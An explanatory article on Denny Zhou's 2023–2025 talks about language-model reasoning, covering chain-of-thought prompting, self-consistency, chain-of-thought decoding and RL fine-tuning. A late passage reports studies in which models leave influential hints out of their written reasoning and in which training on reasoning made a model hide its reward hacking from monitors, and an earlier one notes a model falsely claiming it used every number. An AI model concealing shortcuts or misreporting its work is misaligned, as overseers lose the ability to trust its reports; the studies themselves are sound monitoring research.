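# Denny Zhou's talks on how language models reason, 2023 to 2025

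## The talks, and the argument Zhou made in 2023 and 2024

Denny Zhou is a computer scientist who founded the reasoning team at Google Brain, a research group that later became part of Google DeepMind. The team looked for ways to make large language models (LLMs) solve problems that take several steps. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. The team became known for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. From January 2023 to April 2025, Zhou explained this and related methods in university seminars and conference talks.

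Zhou's earlier work at Google was more practical. The biography for UCSB's *CS Colloquium* (2023) lists SpreadSheetCoder, which generates formulas for Google Sheets users, and MobileBERT, a compact language model for mobile apps. Zhou turned to reasoning around 2018. The Harvard Crimson's *Google DeepMind Researcher Discusses Emergence of Reasoning in AI* (2023) reports that Zhou started with "neurological machines", almost certainly a mishearing of neural logic machines, which are networks designed to apply logical rules. Yale FDS's *Denny Zhou* includes them among Zhou's work. Zhou also co-founded the Conference on Language Modeling and chaired its first meeting in 2024. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in June 2026 that Zhou had left Google for Meta about four months earlier. That August, the newsletter AINews (2026) counted Zhou among Google's prominent departures, which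 supports the report that Zhou left but does not confirm the move to Meta.

For most of 2023, Zhou gave versions of one talk, *Teach Language Models to Reason*. In the abstract for the Stanford NLP version (2023), Zhou wrote about beating the best published results with 1% or even 0.1% of the annotated examples. The abstract for the version at Harvard's Kempner Institute (2023) called the absence of reasoning a "fundamental flaw" in machine learning. By April 2024, the talk had a new title and covered limitations as well as key ideas.

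Some of the talks' dates are unclear. Zhou filed one deck under KDD 2023, a data-mining conference, but dated it September, whereas *kdd2023 notes* (2023), an attendee's record, puts the keynote on 8 August and a panel the same afternoon. Wharton's *LLM Reasoning*, a notice for a statistics seminar, gives no date. Turing's *LLM Reasoning* announces a University of Pennsylvania lecture with the same title and abstract, probably the same event. Its biography describes Zhou as "serving as" general chair of a 2024 conference, which suggests the lecture took place that year. Yale FDS (2023) dates the opening of Yale's data science institute, where Zhou gave a keynote, to 22 September. ICLR's *Invited Talk 3* (2024) lists a workshop appearance by Zhou but gives no title for the talk. CUHK's *IERG5050 Lec 9 LLM Reasoning* (2025), a lecture for a Hong Kong course, credits several further decks. Searches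 in English found no keynote, tutorial or panel after April 2025.

| Date | Venue | Title | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2023 | UCSB, computer science colloquium | Teach Language Models to Reason | Abstract |
| 2 March 2023 | Stanford NLP Seminar | Teach Language Models to Reason | Abstract |
| 8 August 2023 | KDD, Large Language Model Day | Teach Language Models to Reason | Programme; slides dated September 2023 |
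| 15 September 2023 | Kempner Institute, Harvard | Teach Language Models to Reason | Abstract, newspaper report, slides shared with Yale |
| 22 September 2023 | Yale FDS, opening | Not given | Event page, slides shared with Harvard |
| 2023 | Taiwan | Not given | Slides |
| December 2023 | Not given | Teach Language Models to Reason | Slides |
| April 2024 | Not given | LLM Reasoning: Key Ideas and Limitation | Slides |
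| 2024 | ICLR, workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models | Not given | Event page |
| Probably 2024 | Wharton, statistics seminar | LLM Reasoning: Key Ideas and Limitations | Abstract |
| September 2024 | UC Berkeley, online course on LLM agents | Teaching Language Models to Reason | Slides, video |
| 29 April 2025 | Stanford, course CS25 | LLM Reasoning | Slides, video, machine transcript |

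### Learning from a few examples

Zhou opened the early talks with a "little expectation" about AI. In *Teach Language Models to Reason*, Zhou (2023) wanted a system that could learn from only a few examples, as people do, whereas others might want self-driving cars or solutions to the hardest problems in mathematics. Zhou then listed the field's existing attempts to learn from less data, such as semi-supervised learning (which supplements labelled examples with unlabelled ones) and transfer learning (which carries over what a model learned on another task). Zhou judged that none of these had met the expectation, because they all lacked reasoning: "Humans can learn from a few examples because humans can reason."

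Zhou gives no evidence in the talks for this claim about human psychology. His demonstration uses a toy problem: taking the last letter of each word and joining the letters together, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk" and "Bill Gates" gives "ls". A child can do this, but a conventional neural network trained from scratch to map one string to another needs a very large number of labelled pairs. Zhou asked audiences whether a method that needs so much data for such a trivial task deserved to be called AI.

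A user can also give an LLM a task without further training by putting a few solved examples into the prompt (the text the model reads before it writes) and then adding a new question. This is called few-shot prompting. It failed on the last-letter task. Zhou raised the obvious remedy of adding more examples, but still listed few-shot prompting among the methods that fail.

Changing the format of the examples worked. Instead of giving "nk" straight away, the answer for "Elon Musk" first stated that the last letter of "Elon" is "n" and the last letter of "Musk" is "k", then joined the two. Given "Barack Obama", the model followed the same pattern and arrived at "ka". One such example was enough. Ordinary few-shot prompting supplies pairs of input and output, while chain-of-thought prompting adds a "thought" between them. The thought need not be a calculation. On one slide in the September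 deck, Zhou cites Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of written principles, as a case where the thought does not go step by step.

In *Large Language Model Reasoning*, a recorded Stanford lecture from 2025, Zhou recalled choosing last letters after trying first letters and finding that the large models of the day already handled them well. The web is full of initials, so the models had learned from their training text how to string first letters together. When Zhou switched to last letters, every model failed.

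This detail shows that Zhou had checked whether the models were repeating a familiar pattern, and had picked a task where they could not. But a model that solves the last-letter task from one example has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, from which it learned English, spelling and what a last letter is. In the September slides, Zhou credits chain-of-thought prompting with being 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient than the best supervised methods. That ratio covers only the annotated examples for the task, not the text used in pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction. The saving in human labelling is real, and it matters to anyone who has to pay for labels, but it is weak evidence that the models learn as people do.

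Writing out steps was not a new idea either, and Zhou acknowledged this more carefully over time. The December version of his deck *Teach Language Models to Reason* (Zhou, 2023) has three slides headed "CoT Stands on Giants". In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model to solve algebra problems through written explanations in ordinary language. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems with written solutions, and used it to train GPT-3 further. The same year, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models predict a computer program's result by first predicting its intermediate results line by line. All three groups trained their models on worked solutions. Chain-of-thought prompting instead put a few worked solutions in the prompt and did not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

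Zhou's strongest evidence beyond the toy problem came from GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that their largest model would need at least 100 times as much training data to solve 80% of the problems, which would mean hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. Zhou compared this estimate with a new record reached with eight examples. That record also depended on self-consistency, a technique that samples many solutions and takes the most frequent answer, so the written steps alone do not explain it.

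The 2023 slides also include a finding by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues that fits poorly with the comparison to teaching children. A model can reason without examples if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step". Zhou's team had an LLM search for better wordings by showing it earlier attempts with their scores. On GSM8K, with Google's PaLM model, Kojima's phrase reached 71.8%, and the best instruction from the search, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, reached 80.2%. The problems were the same, so a gap of more than eight points from a change of phrasing suggests that a single prompt is a poor measure of what a model can do.

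In 2023, Zhou explained LLMs' ability to reason mostly by scale. His slides compare training an LLM to training a parrot and give "Scaling up!" as the way to make parrots intelligent. On his account, reasoning emerges from pretraining and improves sharply as models and their training data grow, and researchers discovered chain of thought rather than designing it.

### Splitting problems, and storing the prompt in the weights

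The last-letter task also exposed a weakness in chain-of-thought prompting. When the examples in the prompt had two or three words and the test lists had four or more, the method broke down, and accuracy kept falling as the lists grew.

Zhou's answer was least-to-most prompting. The model breaks a problem into easier subproblems, then solves them from simplest to hardest, using earlier answers in later ones. In the last-letter task, the prompt shows the model how to go from a list of *n* words to a list of *n* + 1. Each step attaches one letter to a string the model already has, so the steps don't get harder as the list grows. For "red, green, blue, black", the first two words give "dn", adding "blue" gives "dne", and adding "black" gives "dnek".

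The same procedure works for ordinary word problems. In one of Zhou's examples, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and works 45 hours. The model first breaks the problem into three smaller questions, about regular pay, overtime pay and the total. It then answers them in turn, getting $400 for the regular hours, $60 for five overtime hours at $12 each, and $460 in total. Zhou closed the September deck with a similar example, in which a younger brother cannot divide 51 by 3, so his sister asks him to divide 30 by 3, then 21 by 3, and then add the two answers.

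The team tested the method on two benchmarks for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, the model translates English commands into sequences of actions, so "walk twice" becomes two walking actions. In CFQ, it translates questions into database queries. In the Stanford NLP abstract Zhou described both as "effectively solved", and on CFQ the team used only 1% of the training data. These results are impressive because ordinary neural networks had struggled with both tests. However, both tests come from artificial grammars with a regular structure, and a person who understands that structure wrote the examples showing how to break the problems down. The model applied this approach to longer and stranger cases but did not discover it. This kind of prompt helps less with problems that nobody knows how to divide.

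A prompt written for one task is also inconvenient for everyone else. Zhou therefore asked whether one common prompt could serve all tasks, and presented instruction tuning as the way to get it. A prompt that combined the examples for a great many tasks would be far too long to include with every question, so developers "store" it in the weights by training the model on those examples. In the case on the slides, Google researchers trained PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks. A user could then state a new task and get an answer without supplying any examples. This is called zero-shot prompting, and Zhou described chat as "nothing but zero-shot prompting."

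Describing tuning as a stored prompt is a helpful simplification. Examples in a prompt influence one answer and leave the model unchanged, whereas tuning permanently changes the weights used for every later question. Zhou had some theoretical support for treating the two as related. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, including Zhou, found that a transformer (the network design behind LLMs) can implicitly carry out standard learning algorithms while it reads examples, in effect fitting a small model inside its own activations. Their study dealt with linear models, though, so extending its findings to 1,800 language tasks is an analogy.

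Zero-shot prompting was convenient, but Zhou noted in the April 2024 deck that it was less accurate than prompting with examples. The team next had the model produce its own examples. Zhou (2024), in *LLM Reasoning*, illustrated this with the problem of finding a square's area from the coordinates of its four corners. Told to recall a related problem first, the model brought up the formula for the distance between two points, applied it to two of the corners to get a side length of √32, and gave the area as 32. Zhou reported that this approach, called analogical prompting, outperformed hand-written examples, and he attributed the gain to the model tailoring its examples to each problem.

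The answer of 32 is right, but the model never checked that its two corners were adjacent. If they had been diagonally opposite, the area would have been 16. Where the model should have ruled this out, it made a muddled remark about the distance between opposite sides. In the UCSB abstract, Zhou had called results from chain-of-thought prompting "fully interpretable". A reader can follow what the model wrote here and see that it does not justify the answer.

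### The limits Zhou added in April 2024

In both 2023 decks, Zhou includes a slide announcing "a simple way to solve reasoning". He leaves that slide out of the April 2024 deck, which ends with three failures documented in papers he co-wrote.

The first is distraction. Zhou's team added irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, and accuracy dropped by more than 20 points. In an example on the slides, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and the problem also includes the detail that Maria pays $10 a month in rent. The model subtracted Maria's rent from Lucy's balance and answered $66 instead of $76. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant context recovered part of the lost accuracy. Zhou presented this alongside a psychological study of inattentive children, who also struggle to ignore irrelevant information in arithmetic problems. A simpler explanation may be that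 typical school exercises need nearly every number they include, so a model that has learned to use all of them does well until someone adds an irrelevant one.

The models were also sensitive to the order of the statements in a problem. "If A then B" and "if B then C" together imply that A leads to C, whichever comes first, but the models generally did better when the statements appeared in the order in which the argument uses them. Shuffling them could lower accuracy by more than 30 points on simple logic problems, and the drop grew with the number of statements. Paper Digest's *ICML 2024 Highlights* (2024) summarises the same team's extension of the test to arithmetic, a set of reordered GSM8K problems called R-GSM, where accuracy also fell significantly. Of the three limits, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the models had learned to reason. Unlike a distracting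 sentence, reordering adds nothing to the problem, so a method that follows the logic should give the same answer both times.

The remaining limit concerns self-correction. Several research groups had reported that models improve their answers when asked to review them. Jie Huang and colleagues, again including Zhou, found that on reasoning problems the review made results worse. They traced the reported gains to experiments that used the correct answers to decide when the model should try again. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. If it reviews every answer, it might correct 5 wrong ones and spoil 8 right ones, ending with 67. If it reviews only the 30 wrong answers, the same 5 corrections bring it to 75, but a user wouldn't normally know which answers were wrong. Debate between several copies of a model did no better, and was less accurate than self-consistency. Zhou concluded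 that self-correction needs outside feedback, and gave computer code as the favourable case because a program can be run against tests.

All three papers appeared between early 2023 and February 2024, before OpenAI's o1 drew wide attention to models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, so their figures describe an earlier generation of models. The slides for the Stanford lecture, *LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, 2025), don't mention any of the three limits, but that isn't evidence that anyone has solved them.

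One of the 2025 slides bears on self-correction, apparently by accident. Zhou used it to demonstrate the reasoning of Gemini 2.0 in its thinking mode of December 2024. The task was to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each number once, with only addition and multiplication. The model's working identified 2025 as 45 squared. It also included a plan to multiply everything together, which the model dropped because the product would be too large. This was a kind of revision without outside feedback. The model then produced (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1), which equals 2025 but leaves out 6. Its output also included the false claim that it had used the numbers 1 through 10 exactly once.

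## Reasoning as intermediate tokens, and how an answer is chosen

At the start of the CS25 lecture in April 2025, Zhou raised the question of whether LLMs can reason but declined to answer it, because the answer depends on how reasoning is defined. Zhou defined it narrowly, as the intermediate tokens a model writes between the question and its final answer. By this definition, a model asked for the last letter of each word in "artificial intelligence" reasons if it first picks out "l" and "e" and then joins them, but not if it writes only "le".

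The definition is only about form. The tokens do not have to be true or relevant, and the answer does not have to depend on them, so a bad solution is no evidence against the claim that LLMs reason in this sense. Because the definition is only about form, it also cannot explain why the tokens are useful. Zhou used a theorem and several experiments to explain that.

### What extra tokens make possible

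A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, called its depth. The depth limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it starts its answer. If the model first writes down a partial result, it can read that result back as input and go through all the layers again.

Li, Liu and two colleagues, including Zhou, made this idea precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that if circuits with *T*(*n*) gates can solve a problem for inputs of length *n*, where *T* is a polynomial, then a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve it by writing on the order of *T*(*n*) intermediate tokens.

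The proof assigns one token to each gate. Take a circuit with inputs *a* and *b* that computes "*b* and not *a*". The transformer first writes the value of "not *a*". At the next position it looks up that value and *b*, and writes the output of the AND gate. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it writes 1 both times. A circuit of a million gates takes about a million such steps, each no harder than these two.

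On the CS25 slide, Zhou attributed this power to "constant-size transformers", but "constant-depth" would have been accurate. Only the depth and precision stay constant. The length of the vector that represents each token grows with the logarithm of *n*, because the model has to distinguish more positions. The theorem also allows a different transformer for every input length, and the proof stores the circuit's wiring in the position encoding, a table with one entry per position, so a larger circuit needs a larger table.

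Zhou also told the class that a model with a long enough chain of thought can solve nearly every computable problem. The theorem by Li and colleagues covers only problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. If a single program has to generate the weights for all input lengths, the solvable problems are exactly the class P, those a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

The slide's other claim was that a model that answers directly needs a huge depth or cannot solve the problem at all. This is true only for some problems. With constant depth and precision, a transformer that answers directly cannot tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an even number of ones. For other tasks, such as working out the combined effect of many successive reshufflings of five objects, the same result depends on a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits. Many problems need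 no chain because a model can handle their parts in parallel. A very short chain also adds little. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, similarly concludes that a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the input does not help much, while a number that grows linearly does.

These results are about which weights exist. The researchers set the weights by hand in their proof, which doesn't imply that training would find them. They also trained small transformers on four synthetic tasks. On the reshuffling task, models without written steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five objects, while shallow models with written steps solved it. In a control, models were given the partial results as training targets but could not write them down and reuse them. These models also failed, so the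 gain came from reusing the results and not just from seeing more information in training. However, the researchers designed each chain themselves and trained on up to 64 million examples per run, whereas an LLM facing a new problem has to come up with a useful chain on its own.

### Finding steps that a model can already write

Zhou next claimed that pretrained models can often reason this way before anyone prompts or tunes them for it. One slide shows the opposite view as a common belief, stamped "WRONG", and the next slide reads "All we need is decoding."

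Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Zhou used this problem: I have 3 apples, and my dad has 2 more than me, so how many do we have in total? Greedy decoding gave 5. Zhou then made the model start with its second, third, fourth or fifth most probable token and continue greedily from there.

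| First token | Continuation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the greedy choice) | Number only | 5 |
| I | Works out that the father has 5, then adds 3 | 8 |
| We | States the total without working | 8 |
| You | Works out that the father has 5, then adds 3 | 8 |
| The | States the answer without working | 5 |

The remaining task is to choose a good continuation without knowing the right answer. Zhou considered taking the longest one but preferred the one whose answer the model was most confident in. He reported that the model gave the token "8" a probability of nearly 98% once the steps were written out.

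Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, call the method chain-of-thought decoding and use a slightly different measure of confidence:

Δ = (1/|*A*|) × Σ [*p*₁(*t*) − *p*₂(*t*)], summed over the tokens *t* in the answer *A*

Here *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₂(*t*) are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at position *t*, given all the text before it. The measure is the average gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, a man buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of the price. The correct total is $64. Greedy decoding gave $60, with a gap of 0.029. When the model started from the tenth most likely first token instead, it worked through the problem and reached $64, with a gap of 0.994.

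When a student asked about confidence, Zhou simplified it to the probability of the predicted token. Wang and Zhou had tested that version and found it only slightly worse than the one they used. They also compared ways to choose among ten continuations on the first 100 GSM8K problems, of which greedy decoding solved 44. Choosing the continuation with the highest overall probability solved 37, or 51 after adjusting for length, and choosing by confidence in the answer solved 72.

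On GSM8K as a whole, accuracy rose for every model in the comparison:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, pretrained | 34.8% | 63.2% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 9.9% | 25.1% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.2% | 38.2% |

These results support the claim that worked solutions are already among a pretrained model's likely outputs, but not the claim that "all we need is decoding". When the researchers told PaLM 2 Large to think step by step, it reached 75.1% with a single greedy answer, well above what the decoding method achieved with ten answers. For Mistral, the decoding method did better than the prompt, which reached 17.5%.

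Chain-of-thought decoding also works best on familiar kinds of problems. Wang and Zhou had PaLM 2 Large track a coin through a series of possible flips. With two rounds, the method raised accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four, it reached only 55%, close to chance, because the model lost track of the coin. Correct chains became hard to find once a solution needed three or more steps. Wang and Zhou concluded that on such tasks, worked examples in the prompt do teach the model a procedure.

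For easier problems, Zhou used the decoding results to explain why prompting works. A worked example in the prompt makes step-by-step continuations more probable, so a solution can move from tenth place to first, where greedy decoding finds it. "Let's think step by step" has the same effect without an example. Zhou recalled thinking Kojima's paper was a joke, then trying the phrase on PaLM. Its builders had certainly not prepared it for the phrase, and Zhou was shocked that it worked. Zhou still considered both kinds of prompting "weird", since nobody asking a person for help would first give them a similar problem and its solution.

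### Voting on the answer

Even when a model writes out its steps, greedy decoding has a flaw, which Zhou explained with elementary probability. Let *x* be the question, *r* the reasoning and *y* the final answer. Greedy decoding aims for the single most probable combination of reasoning and answer:

the pair (*r*, *y*) that maximises *P*(*r*, *y* | *x*)

It doesn't always find this pair, since the best token at each step need not lead to the best whole text. But the user does not want the pair anyway. The user wants the most probable answer, whatever reasoning leads to it:

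the *y* that maximises *P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*r*, *y* | *x*), summed over all *r*

The most probable single solution may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose one line of reasoning has a probability of 0.3 and ends in 26, while three others have a probability of 0.2 each and end in 18. The most probable solution gives 26, but 18 is the more probable answer because the three solutions that give it have a total probability of 0.6.

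Summing over every possible text is infeasible, but sampling gives an estimate. If the model answers the same question many times, choosing tokens with some randomness, the share of responses that end in *y* approximates *P*(*y* | *x*). This justifies the vote in self-consistency. The samples need no extra weighting, because more likely solutions already appear more often. In practice researchers adjust the randomness, so the vote reflects a somewhat altered version of the model's distribution.

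Zhou demonstrated the vote on a GSM8K problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The first sampled response subtracts both numbers at once, gets 9 eggs and answers $18. The second sets up the correct expression, 2 × (16 − 4 − 3), but evaluates it as $26. The third subtracts in two stages and also gets $18. The vote selects $18, which two responses reached by different steps.

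Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested the method with 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Both gained 17.9 percentage points, relative improvements of 32% and 30%. In the lecture, Zhou described a jump to 75% and a relative improvement of "nearly 50%", but none of the available baselines gives that figure. The improvement is about 36% over the 55% that OpenAI had reached with GPT-3 and a trained verifier. Zhou also gave 33% for GPT-3 without the verifier, while the paper has 35%.

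The share of samples that agree also indicates how far to trust the answer. Zhou said that accuracy on GSM8K was nearly 100% when more than 80% of the samples agreed. This works only if the model's wrong answers differ from one another. In the problem about the glasses, three other continuations gave the same wrong answer as greedy decoding, $60, so a vote would have chosen it. Without a prompt that elicits written steps, voting over ten samples raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy only from 34.8% to 40.6%.

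Zhou asked the class whether voting makes sense when a model answers without any steps. Zhou said it doesn't, because one can read the answer's probability directly from the model. A student objected that when an answer is several tokens long, the most likely first token might not begin the most likely answer. Zhou found this hard to answer. The student had a point, because picking the most likely token is guaranteed to give the most likely answer only when the answer is one token long, and finding the most likely longer answer requires comparing whole sequences.

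Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning still gain from voting. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1 averages 74% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, with one sample per problem and 83% with a vote among 64. Choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised this to 93%, which suggests that counting votes leaves out some useful information. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Yichao Fu and colleagues (2025) discarded solutions that the model seemed unsure of or gave them less weight in the vote. With 512 samples on the 2025 AIME, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 97.0% with a plain vote and 99.9% with their method. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses confidence in training, ranking a model's own solutions by the measure from chain-of-thought decoding.

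Counting works only if different responses can give exactly the same answer. For open questions, Zhou's team developed universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all its responses and picks the one most consistent with the others. Zhou's example asked where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. The model chose the response that named Japan, China and India. Zhou explained that every other response also named all three countries, except one that left out India. Here the model judges how much the responses overlap instead of counting identical answers, so the probability argument behind the original method no longer provides a guarantee.

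Zhou's last improvement was to combine reasoning with retrieval. The team had a model recall a related problem, as in the example of the square, and also had it "step back" and state the relevant general principle before solving a physics problem. Critics had argued that LLMs merely retrieve what they have seen. Zhou found reasoning and retrieval hard to tell apart and, as someone working in industry, cared only about performance. He also described deep research products, which search the web before writing a report, as the same idea. However, a deep research system can consult a source that the user can check, whereas a model that recalls a formula from its weights may get it wrong.

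### Whether the steps are reasoning, and whether they explain the answer

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues objected to describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They argued that tokens can improve an answer without meaning what they appear to mean. An experiment by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, including Kambhampati, supports this. They trained small transformers to solve mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as the intermediate tokens. Models trained with each maze paired with the steps for a different maze did about as well as models trained with the correct steps, and sometimes better.

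Some evidence from Zhou's own team supports this. Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their worked examples with random ones, producing lines such as "7 + 6 = 5", and left only the final answers intact. The accuracy of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. The model had evidently learned the format from the examples more than the arithmetic. But the content of the steps still matters. When the original chain-of-thought researchers had a model write a row of dots in place of its steps, it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dots storing no partial results. In their proof, the intermediate tokens have to hold the right values, but those values are bare bits that would mean nothing to a reader.

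This objection does not refute Zhou's definition, which does not require the tokens to resemble thought. But Zhou did not keep to that definition throughout the lecture. After warning the class that LLMs are probabilistic models and not humans, Zhou praised the "human-like reasoning process" that emerges from generating one token after another. A rise in accuracy cannot establish that the tokens are human-like reasoning.

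The other dispute is about whether the steps reveal how the model reached its answer, as Zhou's phrase "fully interpretable" implied. In the Stanford NLP abstract of March 2023, Zhou applied the phrase to chain-of-thought prompting combined with self-consistency. The claim is especially doubtful there because self-consistency sums over many solutions, which may contradict one another, so any one of them is only a sample of the reasoning behind the winning answer. Wang and colleagues had also warned in 2022 that models sometimes write nonsensical or false reasoning. In one of their examples, PaLM correctly denied that Albany, Georgia, is the largest Albany in the United States, but cited inaccurate population figures as support.

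Checking a model's written steps can reveal a wrong number but not an influence the model left out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

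Training can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (scoring well through an unintended shortcut) became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. The first run was small and did not involve a production model, and even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. A monitor that reads such reasoning will therefore catch many hacks, but the lack of a mention is not evidence that the model took no shortcut.

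## How reinforcement learning changed the talks

Voting and careful decoding get better answers out of a model without changing it. In the CS25 lecture, Zhou next presented reinforcement learning (RL) as a way to reshape the model's output distribution so that thoughtful responses come first and greedy decoding finds them. A year earlier, the April 2024 deck had mentioned RL only in a list of machine-learning methods that do not learn from a few examples.

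### From human solutions to the model's own

Zhou started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write step-by-step solutions to a set of problems, and developers train the model to give those solutions a higher probability. Zhou told the class that in the summer of 2021 his team had noticed that SFT worked poorly on reasoning. They tried more data, which did not help much, and he drew the lesson "don't scale blindly", but he gave no figures for either result.

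Zhou blamed the human solutions. The alternative is to let the model write its own solutions and keep those that reach the known answer. Eric Zelikman and three colleagues had published such a method, *STaR* (2022). The model attempts many problems, with a few worked examples in its prompt. When it fails, the researchers give it the correct answer and it writes a justification. They fine-tune the model on the correct solutions and the justifications, then repeat. The method works only if the model starts above chance, and GPT-2 could not improve this way even in arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck.

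According to Zhou, STaR was meant to save the cost of human labelling. He was surprised when a colleague told him that a model's own solutions could be better training material than human ones.

In the slides, RL fine-tuning repeats this loop and also lowers the probability of wrong solutions. Zhou credited a member of his team with inventing the method, but believed that several institutions had discovered it independently. The earliest academic paper he had noticed came from ByteDance in January 2024, months before OpenAI's o1. In that paper, *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a model a short round of SFT and then trained it by RL on the same questions. They cite an earlier example from programming, the 2022 paper CodeRL, which used deep RL to generate code.

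Their GSM8K results, with solutions written either in words or as short programs, were:

| Training method | CodeLLAMA 7B, words | CodeLLAMA 7B, programs | Galactica 6.7B, words | Galactica 6.7B, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.6% | 63.7% | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Self-training on correct solutions only | 44.7% | 67.9% | 47.8% | 62.9% |
| ReFT | 53.3% | 75.3% | 48.1% | 68.9% |

RL did better than SFT throughout. Its lead over self-training was nearly nine points for CodeLLAMA with reasoning written in words, but almost nothing for Galactica. The lead can't be credited only to learning from wrong solutions, because ReFT also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Without this penalty, accuracy fell to zero.

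The comparison doesn't test Zhou's diagnosis either, because GPT-3.5-turbo, not people, wrote the SFT solutions. Imitation can also work well with a stronger teacher. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that a small model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Zhou's warning therefore holds better for the short human solutions of 2021 than for SFT in general.

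### The objective and its gradient

Zhou derived RL fine-tuning from what he called the first principle of machine learning: "Directly optimize what we want". For a math problem, we want a correct answer. SFT instead maximises the probability of somebody else's text. RL maximises the expected score of the model's own outputs:

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* is a problem, *y* is a response sampled from the model with weights θ, and *R* is the score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Changing the weights changes how often each response appears, so the gradient has to pass through the probabilities. Write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability of a response. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives the policy gradient:

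∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

Developers estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging.

Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a problem. It gives the right one with probability *p* = 0.2 and the wrong one with probability 0.8, and a single weight θ sets *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − *p* = 0.8 for the right response and −*p* = −0.2 for the wrong one. The policy gradient is

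0.2 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × 0 = 0.16

Adding 0.16 to θ raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to about 22.7%. The model then samples again from its new distribution.

With scores of 1 and 0, wrong responses drop out of the sum. The update is the same as fine-tuning on the correct responses, which is why STaR comes so close to RL. To make wrong responses count, developers can subtract the average score, here 0.2. The right response then scores 0.8 and the wrong one −0.2:

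0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.16

The expected gradient is unchanged, but the variance of a one-sample estimate falls from about 0.102 to 0.058. High variance is the known weakness of REINFORCE, the classical form of this method, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Two popular algorithms reduce the variance. PPO trains an additional network to predict the score. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of ten responses are correct, each correct one counts +2 and each wrong one −0.5.

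Zhou disliked the term "incentivising" for training a model to think. In his account, developers just define a metric, compute its gradient and do backpropagation.

### Why the verifier comes first

One of Zhou's slides reads "A reliable verifier is the most crucial in RL finetuning, not the RL algorithm". This is because correctness enters the formula only through *R*, so if the verifier scores the wrong thing, a better algorithm only makes the model learn the wrong thing faster.

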